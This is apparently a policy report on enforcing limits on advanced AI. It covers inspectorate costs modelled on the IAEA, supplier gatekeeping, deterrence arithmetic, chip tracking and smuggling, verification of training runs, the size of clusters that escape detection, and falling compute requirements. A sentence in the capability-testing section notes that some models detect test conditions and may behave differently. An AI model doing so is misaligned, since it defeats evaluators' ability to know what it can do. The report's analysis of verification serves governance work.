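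The IAEA does much of its monitoring without an inspector present. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets aside €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026, or about €57,000 for each field verification at the 2025 rate.

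The IAEA saves money by concentrating on the most dangerous places. According to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the agency's analysts estimate how long each possible route to a bomb would take a given country. Inspectors check quick routes, and those that use plutonium or highly enriched uranium, more often and more intensively. An AI inspectorate could likewise visit a cluster that could finish a forbidden run in a month more often than one that would need five years.

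€139,000 is a doubtful estimate of the cost for an AI site. Governments and plant operators pay to keep the basic nuclear accounts, which the agency then checks. Spent fuel stays where it is, so a seal on a storage cask can remain useful for years, but a cluster can switch from a lawful job to a forbidden one between inspections. The agency classes any route that takes two years or less as short, while a developer could train a very large model in 100 days.

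More frequent visits would raise the cost sharply. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access at first. Keeping one person on site day and night takes about five employees. At $500,000 each, they would cost $2.5 million a year, roughly 16 times the nuclear figure. People who understand large training runs may cost more than export agents. But an AI inspectorate might start with a few dozen sites instead of 1,367, and remote monitoring could later replace some staff.

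The nuclear record also shows how much harder it is to find undeclared sites. In 2024, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 61 countries had undeclared material or activities, so it could vouch only for their declared material. In Iran, it concluded that three undeclared locations had belonged to a nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s, but only about two decades later, after Iran had tried to clean up the sites. The IAEA can also lose the ability to verify declared sites. According to an EU statement, in 2025 the agency could draw no conclusion about previously declared material at several Iranian facilities.

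An inspectorate also has to collect its budget. Member states owed €124.2 million of their 2025 contributions, nearly a third of the total, when the EU complained about the arrears. A treaty that relies on continuous inspection would need more dependable funding.

### Making suppliers do some of the policing

A government can reduce its own enforcement costs by making companies refuse to help offenders. Legal scholars call such companies *gatekeepers*. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should punish people who could have prevented misconduct they did not commit, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud or employers who hire illegal immigrants. Unlike a whistleblower, who may only be able to report misconduct, a gatekeeper can prevent it by refusing to help.

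Kraakman thought the strategy suited serious misconduct that workable penalties on offenders fail to deter, when gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to refuse to help. He also thought that gatekeepers must be able to block the misconduct reliably, even if the offender looks for a less scrupulous supplier, and that the law must be able to get them to detect it at reasonable cost.

Chip makers can enforce rules reliably because a developer whom Nvidia turns away has few other places to buy comparable chips, at least outside China. Cloud providers are better placed to detect a forbidden training run, but a rejected customer needs to find only one careless provider among the 200 or so companies that rent out AI chips.

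Gatekeepers also tend to refuse too often, because wrongly accepting a customer risks a large fine, while wrongly rejecting a university loses only a small account. The government spends less, but more harmless work is stopped, and that loss does not appear in any agency's budget. A regulator can reduce the problem by protecting suppliers that have followed a clear checking procedure.

A capability ban has fewer natural gatekeepers. Investors, landlords and employees can refuse to take part in a large project, but a small group that already owns its hardware may not need any of them.

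### Penalties and the chance of getting caught

The usual starting point for thinking about deterrence is Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, an economist's account of how offenders respond to incentives. In its simplest form, a person breaks the law if the expected gain exceeds the expected punishment:

expected punishment = probability of detection and conviction × penalty

A one-in-ten chance of a $10 million fine is thus equivalent to a certain fine of $1 million for an offender who is indifferent to risk. This makes high penalties attractive to governments, because lengthening a sentence requires only a change in the statute, while detecting more offenses requires more inspectors. But according to *Economics of Criminal Behaviour*, a survey of the research, most studies of ordinary crime find that the probability of punishment deters crime, and that severity does too, but to a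 lesser degree.

The rule helps to explain why suppliers are easier to deter than developers. If a cloud company rents out the chips for a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations at the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, it collects between $84 million and $281 million. If it keeps 20 percent of that as profit and the law, like US export controls, allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, the deal stops being worthwhile once the chance of punishment passes 10 percent.

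A fine of twice the rent, however, would not deter a developer that expects its model to earn 100 times the rent, even if punishment were certain. Legislators can raise the fine, but a company cannot pay more than it has. Peters calls the current penalty limits too low to deter people who export restricted goods, whose profits are modest compared with what such a developer expects.

The threat of prison adds some deterrence, especially for employees. A salaried engineer has much less to gain from a forbidden system than the founder who would own it, but faces the same sentence. Founders, however, may believe that a superintelligence would put them beyond the reach of any court. Others may think that a rival will build one anyway, or that their own system is safe. A rational person who held any of these beliefs could ignore the threat of a 20-year sentence.

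A deeper problem is that some harm from AI could be irreversible. Becker's theory treats both crime and crime-fighting as losses to society. An entry on Becker's paper in the *Encyclopedia of Law and Economics* describes an "optimal amount of crime", at which the total loss is smallest. Society can live with some tax evasion because catching every last evader would cost more than they owe, and those it catches can pay the money back. If a single illegal AI system could kill or disempower everyone, the tolerable number of violations would be zero or extremely close to it, and punishing the offender afterwards would be useless and perhaps impossible.

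### When one violation is enough

The number of capable actors matters much more under these conditions. Suppose each of N actors has a 1 percent chance of violating the ban in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none does is 0.99^N.

| Capable actors | Chance that nobody violates in a year | Individual risk needed for a 95% chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | About 1 in 100 |
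| 12 | 89% | 1 in 230 |
| 43 | 65% | 1 in 840 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 in 1,950 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 1 in 19,500 |

The rows for 12 and 43 actors correspond to the earlier estimates of how many developers could attempt superintelligence. With 1,000 capable actors, the authority has to make each one about 200 times more reliable than if there were five. Adding years has the same effect as adding actors. If five actors each have a 1 percent chance of violating the prohibition in any year, the chance of no violations over ten years is 61 percent.

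The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a published breakthrough or a war could tempt many developers at once. Suppose that each year has a 10 percent chance of such an event, that each actor then has a 10 percent chance of violating the ban, and that nobody violates it in other years. Each actor's overall risk is still 1 percent a year, but with 100 actors, the chance of a year without violations rises from 37 percent to 90 percent because the violations are concentrated in fewer years. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance of a violation in a given year if the true average risk is known and the actors respond to the same events. A drafter could reasonably give more attention to preventing such events, for instance by controlling the release of new training methods.

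By contrast, if developers cheat mainly because they have seen a competitor cheat, imitation adds violations without changing the chance of the first, which may be the only one that matters.

Actors also differ in how likely they are to violate a prohibition. If four laboratories each have a 1 percent chance of violating it and a fifth has a 50 percent chance, the chance that none of them does is 48 percent, and nearly all of the risk comes from the fifth. An authority with good intelligence about that laboratory could achieve more than one that visits all five equally often.

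Detection also changes the result, but only if it comes before an attempt is completed. An authority that stops nine out of ten attempts in time cuts each actor's chance of success from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. With 100 actors, this raises the chance that nobody succeeds from 37 percent to 90 percent.

### Three ways to enforce a prohibition

The example below compares an input rule on ten chip firms, an input rule on 1,000 cloud providers and a capability ban that officials enforce by investigating suspects. Each added government post costs $500,000 a year, a figure based on the Bureau's budget requests. The other numbers are assumptions unless the text gives a source.

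For the chip firms, ten officials track each firm's sales, and others make 2,000 checks on buyers at $47,000 per check, the Bureau's upper-bound price. Each firm spends $10 million on compliance. Refusals or delays cost a hundred legitimate buyers $1 million each.

Monitoring a cloud provider costs $150,000 a year, the same as monitoring a nuclear site, converted at $1.10 to the euro. A hundred officials look for unregistered providers and for customers who split their orders. Compliance costs each provider $93,000, based on the Commerce Department's high estimate. In addition, 1,000 legitimate customers lose $100,000 each.

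Under the ban, 20 officials watch each of a dozen laboratories, and each laboratory spends $10 million on compliance. Investigators receive 2,000 leads a year about possible secret projects. Each lead takes one person three months to check, and in 2 percent of cases officials halt a harmless project worth $5 million.

| Yearly cost | 10 chip firms | 1,000 cloud providers | Ban enforced by investigation |
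|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | $50 million | $150 million | $120 million |
| Search | $94 million | $50 million | $250 million |
| Compliance | $100 million | $93 million | $120 million |
| Harmless work stopped | $100 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| Total | $344 million | $393 million | $690 million |

The rule on cloud providers covers a hundred times as many firms as the rule on chip makers but costs only 14 percent more to enforce. Monitoring a few chip makers is cheap, but their chips pass through many hands, and the authority has to check where they end up. If smuggling forced it to double the number of checks, the chip rule would cost more than the cloud rule.

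The cost of the ban depends mostly on the number of leads. Each lead costs $125,000 to investigate and stops harmless work worth another $100,000 on average. With 100 leads a year, the total falls to about $263 million, which makes the ban the cheapest of the three. It becomes more expensive than the chip rule at about 460 leads and the cloud rule at about 680. With 20,000 leads, it would cost $4.7 billion. A capability ban is therefore cheap to enforce when only a few conspicuous laboratories could break it, but very expensive if thousands of small groups might.

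These differences are tiny compared with the harm the law is meant to prevent. If we assume that a violation would cause a loss of $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, an extra $346 million a year would be worth spending even if it cut the yearly chance of a violation by only one in 290,000. The same arithmetic would justify almost any scheme, however useless, so it helps only where there is evidence that the money lowers the risk.

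All three columns omit a larger sum, the value of the advanced AI that the law is meant to stop. Critics such as Daniel Castro would count these lost benefits as a cost, and they could be worth trillions of dollars. Supporters of a ban would reply that nobody can collect such benefits from an uncontrollable system. The gap between the two sides' estimates could easily exceed an agency's entire spending on inspectors.

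## Checking what an enforcer can detect

Spending on inspectors lowers the risk only if they can detect what the law forbids. A chip factory is easy to see, but a new training method or a model's ability to hack into computers leaves almost no physical trace.

Most of the detailed research concerns treaties between states that distrust each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to check rules on AI work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues draws on both studies and on 2024 work by Scher and Thiergart.

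### Chip production

TSMC makes most AI chips on versions of its five-nanometre process, which Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run. Inspectors could recognise the chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, so phone chips from the same plants could leave without much delay. Under the treaty, inspectors would follow each AI chip from fabrication through packaging and assembly to a monitored data centre. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

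Nobody has yet run such a system for chips, so the evidence comes from other industries. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of certain former missile plants. They could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a missile, and sometimes x-ray it. A chip is much smaller than a missile, and its function is harder to tell from the outside, so inspectors would have to work inside the plant.

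Foreign inspectors need the host government's consent to monitor chip production. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is not counted as a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty but admits nuclear inspectors under a separate arrangement. That arrangement could serve as a model for chip inspections. China has a growing chip industry, which foreign inspectors could monitor only if China joined the agreement.

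### Where the chips go after the sale

Chips are harder to follow once they leave the factory. An authority can collect sales records from chip designers, distributors and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, and compare them with what owners declare. The US has already tried this kind of tracking under its export controls, with poor results.

Nvidia has struggled to account for chips it designed, even when checking a single large customer. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, reportedly imported at least 136,000 of them between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it could not find about 50,000, more than a third, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all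 of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. But two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia told officials it had visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

Estimates of the total vary widely:

- Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.
- One network of Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China, according to press reports that Grunewald cites. Some of these may also be among Megaspeed's purchases.
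- China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an Epoch AI analysis, considers the gap consistent with smuggling. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, it would pay for about 100,000.

These figures overlap, so adding them would count some chips twice. The trade gap is also indirect evidence, since two countries can record the same shipment differently for innocent reasons. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips located abroad but used remotely from China together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Much of the remote use was legal, at least before the November 2026 rule.

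Investigators found much of this in ordinary documents. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the non-profit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company registers to trace chips to China through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries. Electricity needs are another check. In the $2.5 billion smuggling case that prosecutors brought in March 2026, a Bangkok firm reportedly received servers that would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. An exporter could have made that comparison before shipping, but in practice documents have mostly exposed diversion after the chips had gone.

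Physical checks can be quicker, and inspectors do not have to count every chip. Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. If 1 percent of an owner's chips are missing, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If 37 percent are missing, as in Nvidia's first audit of Megaspeed, a sample of ten has a 99 percent chance. Sampling works only if a register lists every chip, the inspector picks the serial numbers and the owner has to produce those chips promptly. Chips sold before the register began are the hardest to check because someone has to find them first.

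Chips could also help report their own location. In a common proposal, a chip sends a signed reply to a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. That can rule out some countries but is too imprecise to identify a building. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that existing chips lacked tracking software and that owners could decline to install it. They expect tracking to work better against individuals than against governments, which could probably defeat the security of current chips.

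### Large data centres

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw more than 125 megawatts before cooling if it used as much power per chip as Amazon's 2023 cluster. It would need a substation, heavy transmission lines and equipment to remove the heat. All of these are visible in satellite images, some even in images that anyone can buy. Scher and colleagues believe that intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as about 10,000 H100s, and that finding the large ones would take days or weeks.

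The evidence is good for commercial sites, many of which are publicly announced by their owners. It is weaker for sites that a government is determined to hide, so Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to other methods. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants use about as much power as these sites, so inspectors might have to visit them too.

Inspectors inside a site can quickly tell a data center from a smelter by its racks of servers and cooling equipment, but getting in is difficult. The draft treaty provides for challenge inspections, in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the treaty's executive council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention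 has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it.

### What a cluster is doing

To enforce a compute cap, inspectors must know what the chips in a building are being used for. The simplest distinction is between training a new model and running an existing one. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables between chips, which would make large-scale training impractical but let a company keep serving its users. Patterns in power use can also help distinguish the two activities, though Baker and colleagues consider them too coarse to enforce rules on particular kinds of training.

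To check a training run in detail, inspectors would ask the developer to declare its code, data and results. They would then need to establish that the declaration is true and that it accounts for nearly all of the chips' time. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to do this:

- The AI chips keep signed records of the code and data they process. This gives the most complete view, but only if the owner cannot tamper with the chips.
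- Separate devices copy a random sample of the traffic between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work. To capture all of the traffic, manufacturers would have to redesign some of the networking equipment.
- A computer that both sides trust repeats random pieces of the declared training, while power meters show whether the declared work explains the cluster's total use. Researchers still have to find reliable ways to catch faked results.

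Parts of this already exist. Nvidia and other chip designers have built or announced *confidential computing*, which lets a chip process data that the chip's owner cannot read. The UK AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with Anthropic to run safety tests without either side exposing its secrets. But the security of current chips is doubtful. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component. If AI chips had a flaw that software could not fix, replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

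Power meters avoid that problem but leave a margin of error. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, a 5 percent margin equals the work of 5,000 chips, which could complete 10²⁴ operations in less than two and a half days. Meters might therefore be accurate enough to enforce a cap of 10²⁷ operations at such a site, but not one of 10²⁴.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets a similar standard for confining chips to inference. It proposes three tests, one of which is a check that accounts for more than 95 percent of a cluster's computation. Its author would be confident that the restriction would slow training substantially if any one of the tests were met, but knows of no prototype that meets one. *If you can't trust then verify* presents another draft scheme for looking inside data centres, and many pieces of that scheme also need extensive work.

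Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that on-chip controls able to withstand covert cheating by a state would take two to five years to develop. Adding them to existing chips might take another year or two, if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Until then, the treaty relies on inspectors at each site. If the inspectors could not be sure what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, which inspectors can already confirm.

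Some advocates think human auditors could do most of the monitoring. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies instead of waiting for new technology. Permanent inspectors are common in other industries. The US nuclear regulator stations two at each commercial power plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without government inspectors present. An auditor who can read a laboratory's logs and question its engineers might well detect more than a power meter can. But the auditor would also see trade secrets, and would learn little about projects outside the companies that had granted access.

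In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

### Small clusters and the 730-day calculation

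Scher and colleagues calculate how long a cluster at the treaty's limit of 16 H100s would take to reach its cap of 10²⁴ operations, using 8-bit numbers at half the chips' top speed:

10²⁴ operations ÷ (16 chips × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.5) = 63 million seconds, or about 730 days

The slower assumptions used earlier gave more than six and a half years. A two-year run would be unprecedented, and someone might notice it. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the treaty, concedes in a post about the thresholds that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". The next table uses the same fast assumption and the power use of Amazon's cluster.

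| H100s in the cluster | Power, excluding cooling | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How easily authorities could find it | Treaty's target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 125 megawatts | 3 hours | Easily | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 12.5 megawatts | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easily | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 megawatts | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 125 kilowatts | 117 days | With difficulty | Day 100 |
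| 16 | 20 kilowatts | 730 days | Probably not reliably | Year 2 |

A lower limit covers more of the hardware that someone could misuse, but adds clusters that are harder to find. A cluster that draws twenty kilowatts uses about as much power as two or three home car chargers, so neither a satellite nor an electricity company would notice anything odd.

Clusters of 100 to 1,000 chips are more worrying than clusters of 16 because they are hard to find and fairly fast. A cluster of 300 could finish a forbidden run in 39 days, while the treaty allows 100 days to register clusters of that size. Scher and colleagues' plan for finding them relies mainly on domestic authorities, who can use sales records, payments for surrendered chips, undercover purchases and surveillance of the black market. A foreign inspector has fewer of these powers and depends more on informants and intelligence agencies.

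The same arithmetic can help a drafter choose a cap. If authorities can reliably find only clusters of 10,000 or more H100s, the owner of a slightly smaller one could complete about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days without being detected. The authorities could therefore enforce a cap of about 10²⁶ on runs of that length, but not one much lower. If they could find every cluster of 1,000, they could enforce a cap of about 10²⁵. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a cap of 10²⁶, which satellites could help enforce, would allow a good deal of frontier work. A cap of 10²⁴ would stop more of it, but only if the police in every participating country searched diligently for small clusters.

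Strong checks at large sites cannot make up for weak detection at hidden ones. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations at declared sites but only 20 percent at hidden ones, a violator who can use either has an 80 percent chance of escaping.

### Research

Some research is easy to monitor because researchers publish it, and governments can see much of the research they fund. If an approved training run used a technique missing from the treaty's approved list, that would suggest somebody had done forbidden research.

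Secret research leaves less to inspect, so enforcers depend on people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Governments could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in organisations whose projects resemble forbidden research. The treaty would void any contract that stopped staff from reporting violations and offer informants asylum.

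Reporting works best against large projects. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one would report it. With ten people, the chance would be 10 percent. The true figures could be much lower, since the leaders of a secret project would choose loyal staff. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially read their employer's declarations, so they can spot false statements, and having inspectors regularly meet employees in person.

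Interviews, whistleblowing and intelligence gathering need no new technology, and other inspectorates already use them. International nuclear inspectors interview plant operators, but their agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services instead of its own work. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these methods work. They also expect them to weaken as AI automates more research, because fewer people will know what a project is doing. No method in either study would reliably detect an alternative approach to AI that needed only a few researchers and ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge is possible.

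### Capability itself

A capability ban is the hardest to monitor, because inspectors must find a model, get access to it, and then work out what it can do. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities than computing, but they chose computing because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training. Scaling laws predict a model's error only while the algorithms and data quality stay the same, and connecting that error to an ability such as designing a weapon requires further guesswork.

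Tests of a finished model are more informative, but they are much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a realistic test network without help can hack, but one that fails may have been prompted badly, given too little time or tested without a tool it needed. Drawing out a model's best performance is called *elicitation*, and MIRI lists poor elicitation among the main weaknesses of current tests. Another is that results on tidy test problems may not carry over to real work.

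A model that fails a task many times in testing may still be able to do it. If it fails 300 times in a row, testers can be 95 percent confident that it succeeds less than 1 percent of the time under those conditions. But a model that succeeds on average once in 200 attempts has a 22 percent chance of failing all 300. A user who can try 1,000 times with that model has a 99 percent chance of at least one success, which is enough for an attack that has to work only once.

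The result also applies only to the system tested. A developer may later add more training, better instructions or software that lets the model run code, as the hobbyist with the open-weight model did. An authority can require new tests after each major change, but not for copies outside its control. Some models also detect test conditions and may behave differently under them.

These weaknesses matter less to a prosecutor than to a regulator. A prosecutor has to prove that the system has a forbidden ability, and one well-documented demonstration may be enough. A regulator who licenses a model needs to know that the ability is absent, which no existing test can establish for a broad ability like hacking. A drafter can define the offence as a model passing a named test, so that developers know what is prohibited, but a model that fails the test would be legal and might still be unsafe.

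### What each rule requires an enforcer to see

The last column describes the position at the end of 2026.

| Rule | What the enforcer has to see | Can the enforcer see it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on chip makers | The output and first buyers of a few companies | Yes, if the host governments cooperate |
| Controls on exports and resale | Where each chip is after the first sale | Partly; investigators often discover diversion too late |
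| Duty to report large clusters | Sites with about 10,000 H100s or more | Usually; a state's secret site might escape |
| Training cap of 10²⁶ operations | Large sites and the work inside them | Most sites, yes; the work only with inspectors or auditors inside |
| Training cap of 10²⁴ operations | Clusters of a few hundred chips, and small shares of the work at large sites | Not reliably |
| Limit of 16 H100s per unmonitored cluster | Any building that holds more than two ordinary AI servers | Not reliably |
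| Restrictions on research | What particular people are working on | Published work, yes; large secret projects, perhaps; small ones, rarely |
| Capability ban | That a model exists, and what it can do | Some abilities, once testers have the model; never a reliable proof that an ability is absent |

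## Testing how long a chokepoint will hold

An authority that can find every cluster of 10,000 H100s can stop dangerous training runs only while those runs need clusters that large. The number of chips required for a given result has been falling for years, while the number in circulation has been rising. China is building its own chip industry, and some people obtain a capable model without training one. These changes are happening at very different speeds, and the fastest may determine how long control of a few suppliers lasts.

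### Less computing for the same performance

Developers keep finding model designs, data and training settings that reach the same performance with fewer operations. Researchers call this a gain in *algorithmic efficiency*. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and others compared hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance fell to roughly a third each year.

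Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a different method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and estimated about sixfold. They first had to put models of different ages on one scale, because an old model may score zero on a new test while a new model gets nearly full marks on an old one. They used 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests to give each model a capability score and each test a difficulty score, so that the gap between the two predicted the model's result on the test.

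They then looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models of the same generation share a training recipe and differ in size, so comparing them shows how much capability extra compute buys by itself. Ho and colleagues credited the rest of the improvement in leading models to better algorithms. It came to 0.297 points a year, which they converted into a saving in compute:

yearly saving = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

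Here 0.168 is the number of points a model gains when its training compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

The sixfold figure depends heavily on which Llama generation the calculation uses, and each generation supplied only four models. The first two generations give fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range runs from no saving to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. A higher figure than the earlier study's also does not establish that progress has sped up, because that study measured how well models predict text, while test scores also reflect later stages of training.

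### Whether small developers get the same gains

Both estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this with small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed recent improvements from a Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it 7.9-fold, well below the 21.7-fold reduction expected from multiplying the separate savings.

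Gundlach and colleagues estimate from published work that other improvements contributed less than a factor of ten. That puts the total saving at small scale between 2012 and 2023 at less than 100-fold (less than about 1.5-fold a year), compared with about 22,000-fold (about 2.5-fold a year) in the earlier study.

Most of the difference seems to come from the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which help more as runs get larger. The Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 for an easy performance target and 29 for a harder one. Together the two changes account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct at 2023 levels of compute, although this figure relies on extrapolating far beyond their experiments.

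If they are right, small developers have benefited much less than large ones, and capabilities will reach them more slowly than a threefold or sixfold rate implies. But the models in these experiments were tiny, with at most 29 million weights. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) identifies GPT-4 as the first training run above 10²⁵ operations, so a developer at the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ would have about a tenth of the compute used at the frontier in 2023. The Transformer's advantage is already large at that scale, so the result is more reassuring about hobbyists than about a national laboratory.

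*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts an extreme version of the finding into a formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Raising A from 10 to 100 changes nothing if T stays at 10, but raises capability tenfold if T is 100. If capability works this way, a compute cap would hold even if AI systems began inventing much better algorithms. The paper also suggests another explanation, that developers found methods suited to large runs because they were scaling up their compute. Under a cap, the same researchers would have a strong reason to look for methods suited to small runs.

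### The requirement in four years

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, or 11,600 H100s for 100 days on the fast assumption used earlier. The table divides this compute requirement by 1.5, 3 or 6 for each year that passes. The 1.5 rate is the rough upper limit for small models in Gundlach and colleagues' work.

| Years from now | H100s needed at 1.5-fold a year | At threefold | At sixfold |
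|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,600 | 11,600 | 11,600 |
| 1 | 7,700 | 3,900 | 1,900 |
| 2 | 5,200 | 1,300 | 320 |
| 3 | 3,400 | 430 | 54 |
| 4 | 2,300 | 143 | 9 |

At the 2025 price of H100s, the chips needed at the start cost about $360 million. After four years, the chips needed cost $4.5 million at the threefold rate and $280,000 at the sixfold rate. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, which would reduce the costs after four years to about $1.1 million and $70,000.

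Falls of this size have happened before. Training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper chips and better algorithms together cut the cost by a factor of at least 200 in four years.

A drafter can also calculate how long it will take before the work fits into a cluster that the authorities would probably miss.

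| Largest cluster that escapes detection | Time until it is enough, at 1.5-fold a year | At threefold | At sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 4 months | 7 weeks | 1 month |
| 1,000 H100s | 6 years | 2.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 100 H100s | 12 years | 4.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 16 H100s | 16 years | 6 years | 3.7 years |

An authority that can find only clusters of 10,000 chips gains about two years, at the threefold rate, by learning to find clusters of 1,000. Learning to do this could take its inspectors much of that time.

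The projection assumes that efficiency improves at a steady rate and that small runs benefit as much as large ones. It also assumes that outsiders learn the new methods, which has become less certain. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. The projection also uses an average test score to represent the particular ability that the law forbids. The compute needed for an ability such as hacking could fall faster or more slowly than the compute needed to reach a given average score.

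A perfectly effective halt on research would hold the requirement at 11,600 chips. If the halt only cut the pace of progress by half, every time in the second table would double, and four years would bring two years' worth of gains, lowering the requirement to about 1,300 chips at the threefold rate or 320 at the sixfold rate. If someone leaked two years' worth of methods that laboratories had already discovered but kept secret, the requirement for outsiders would fall by a factor of 9 or 36, even if all new research had stopped. If AI systems doubled the pace of research before a halt took effect, the times in the table would shrink by half.

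### More chips in circulation

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, put the world's stock of AI chips above 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates how many chips each large designer has sold and converts them to H100-equivalents by comparing their top speeds on 8-bit numbers with an H100's. Most estimates in its database, *AI Chip Sales*, have a range of about a factor of two, and the totals do not subtract chips that owners have retired.

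Epoch AI estimates that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but 2.6-fold in the most recent year covered by its *AI chips*. Sales growth has slowed similarly. The computing power that companies buy each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

Even with slower growth, a violator already needs only a very small share of the stock. A cluster of 11,600 H100s is less than one chip in 1,200 of a 15-million-chip stock. An authority that could account for 99.9 percent of the world's chips would still be missing 15,000, more than the violator needs. If the stock grows 2.6-fold over a year and the compute requirement falls threefold, the violator needs only about one chip in 10,000.

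Ownership, however, has become more concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. This makes most chips easy to monitor. But if the world's stock equals 15 million H100 chips, the other 29 percent equals more than 4 million, enough for about 375 clusters of 11,600 each. Many of those chips presumably belong to other large companies that an inspector could also find.

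### Chinese chip production

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much wider, because Huawei's best chip is about half as fast as an Nvidia H100. Huawei's chips will provide the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

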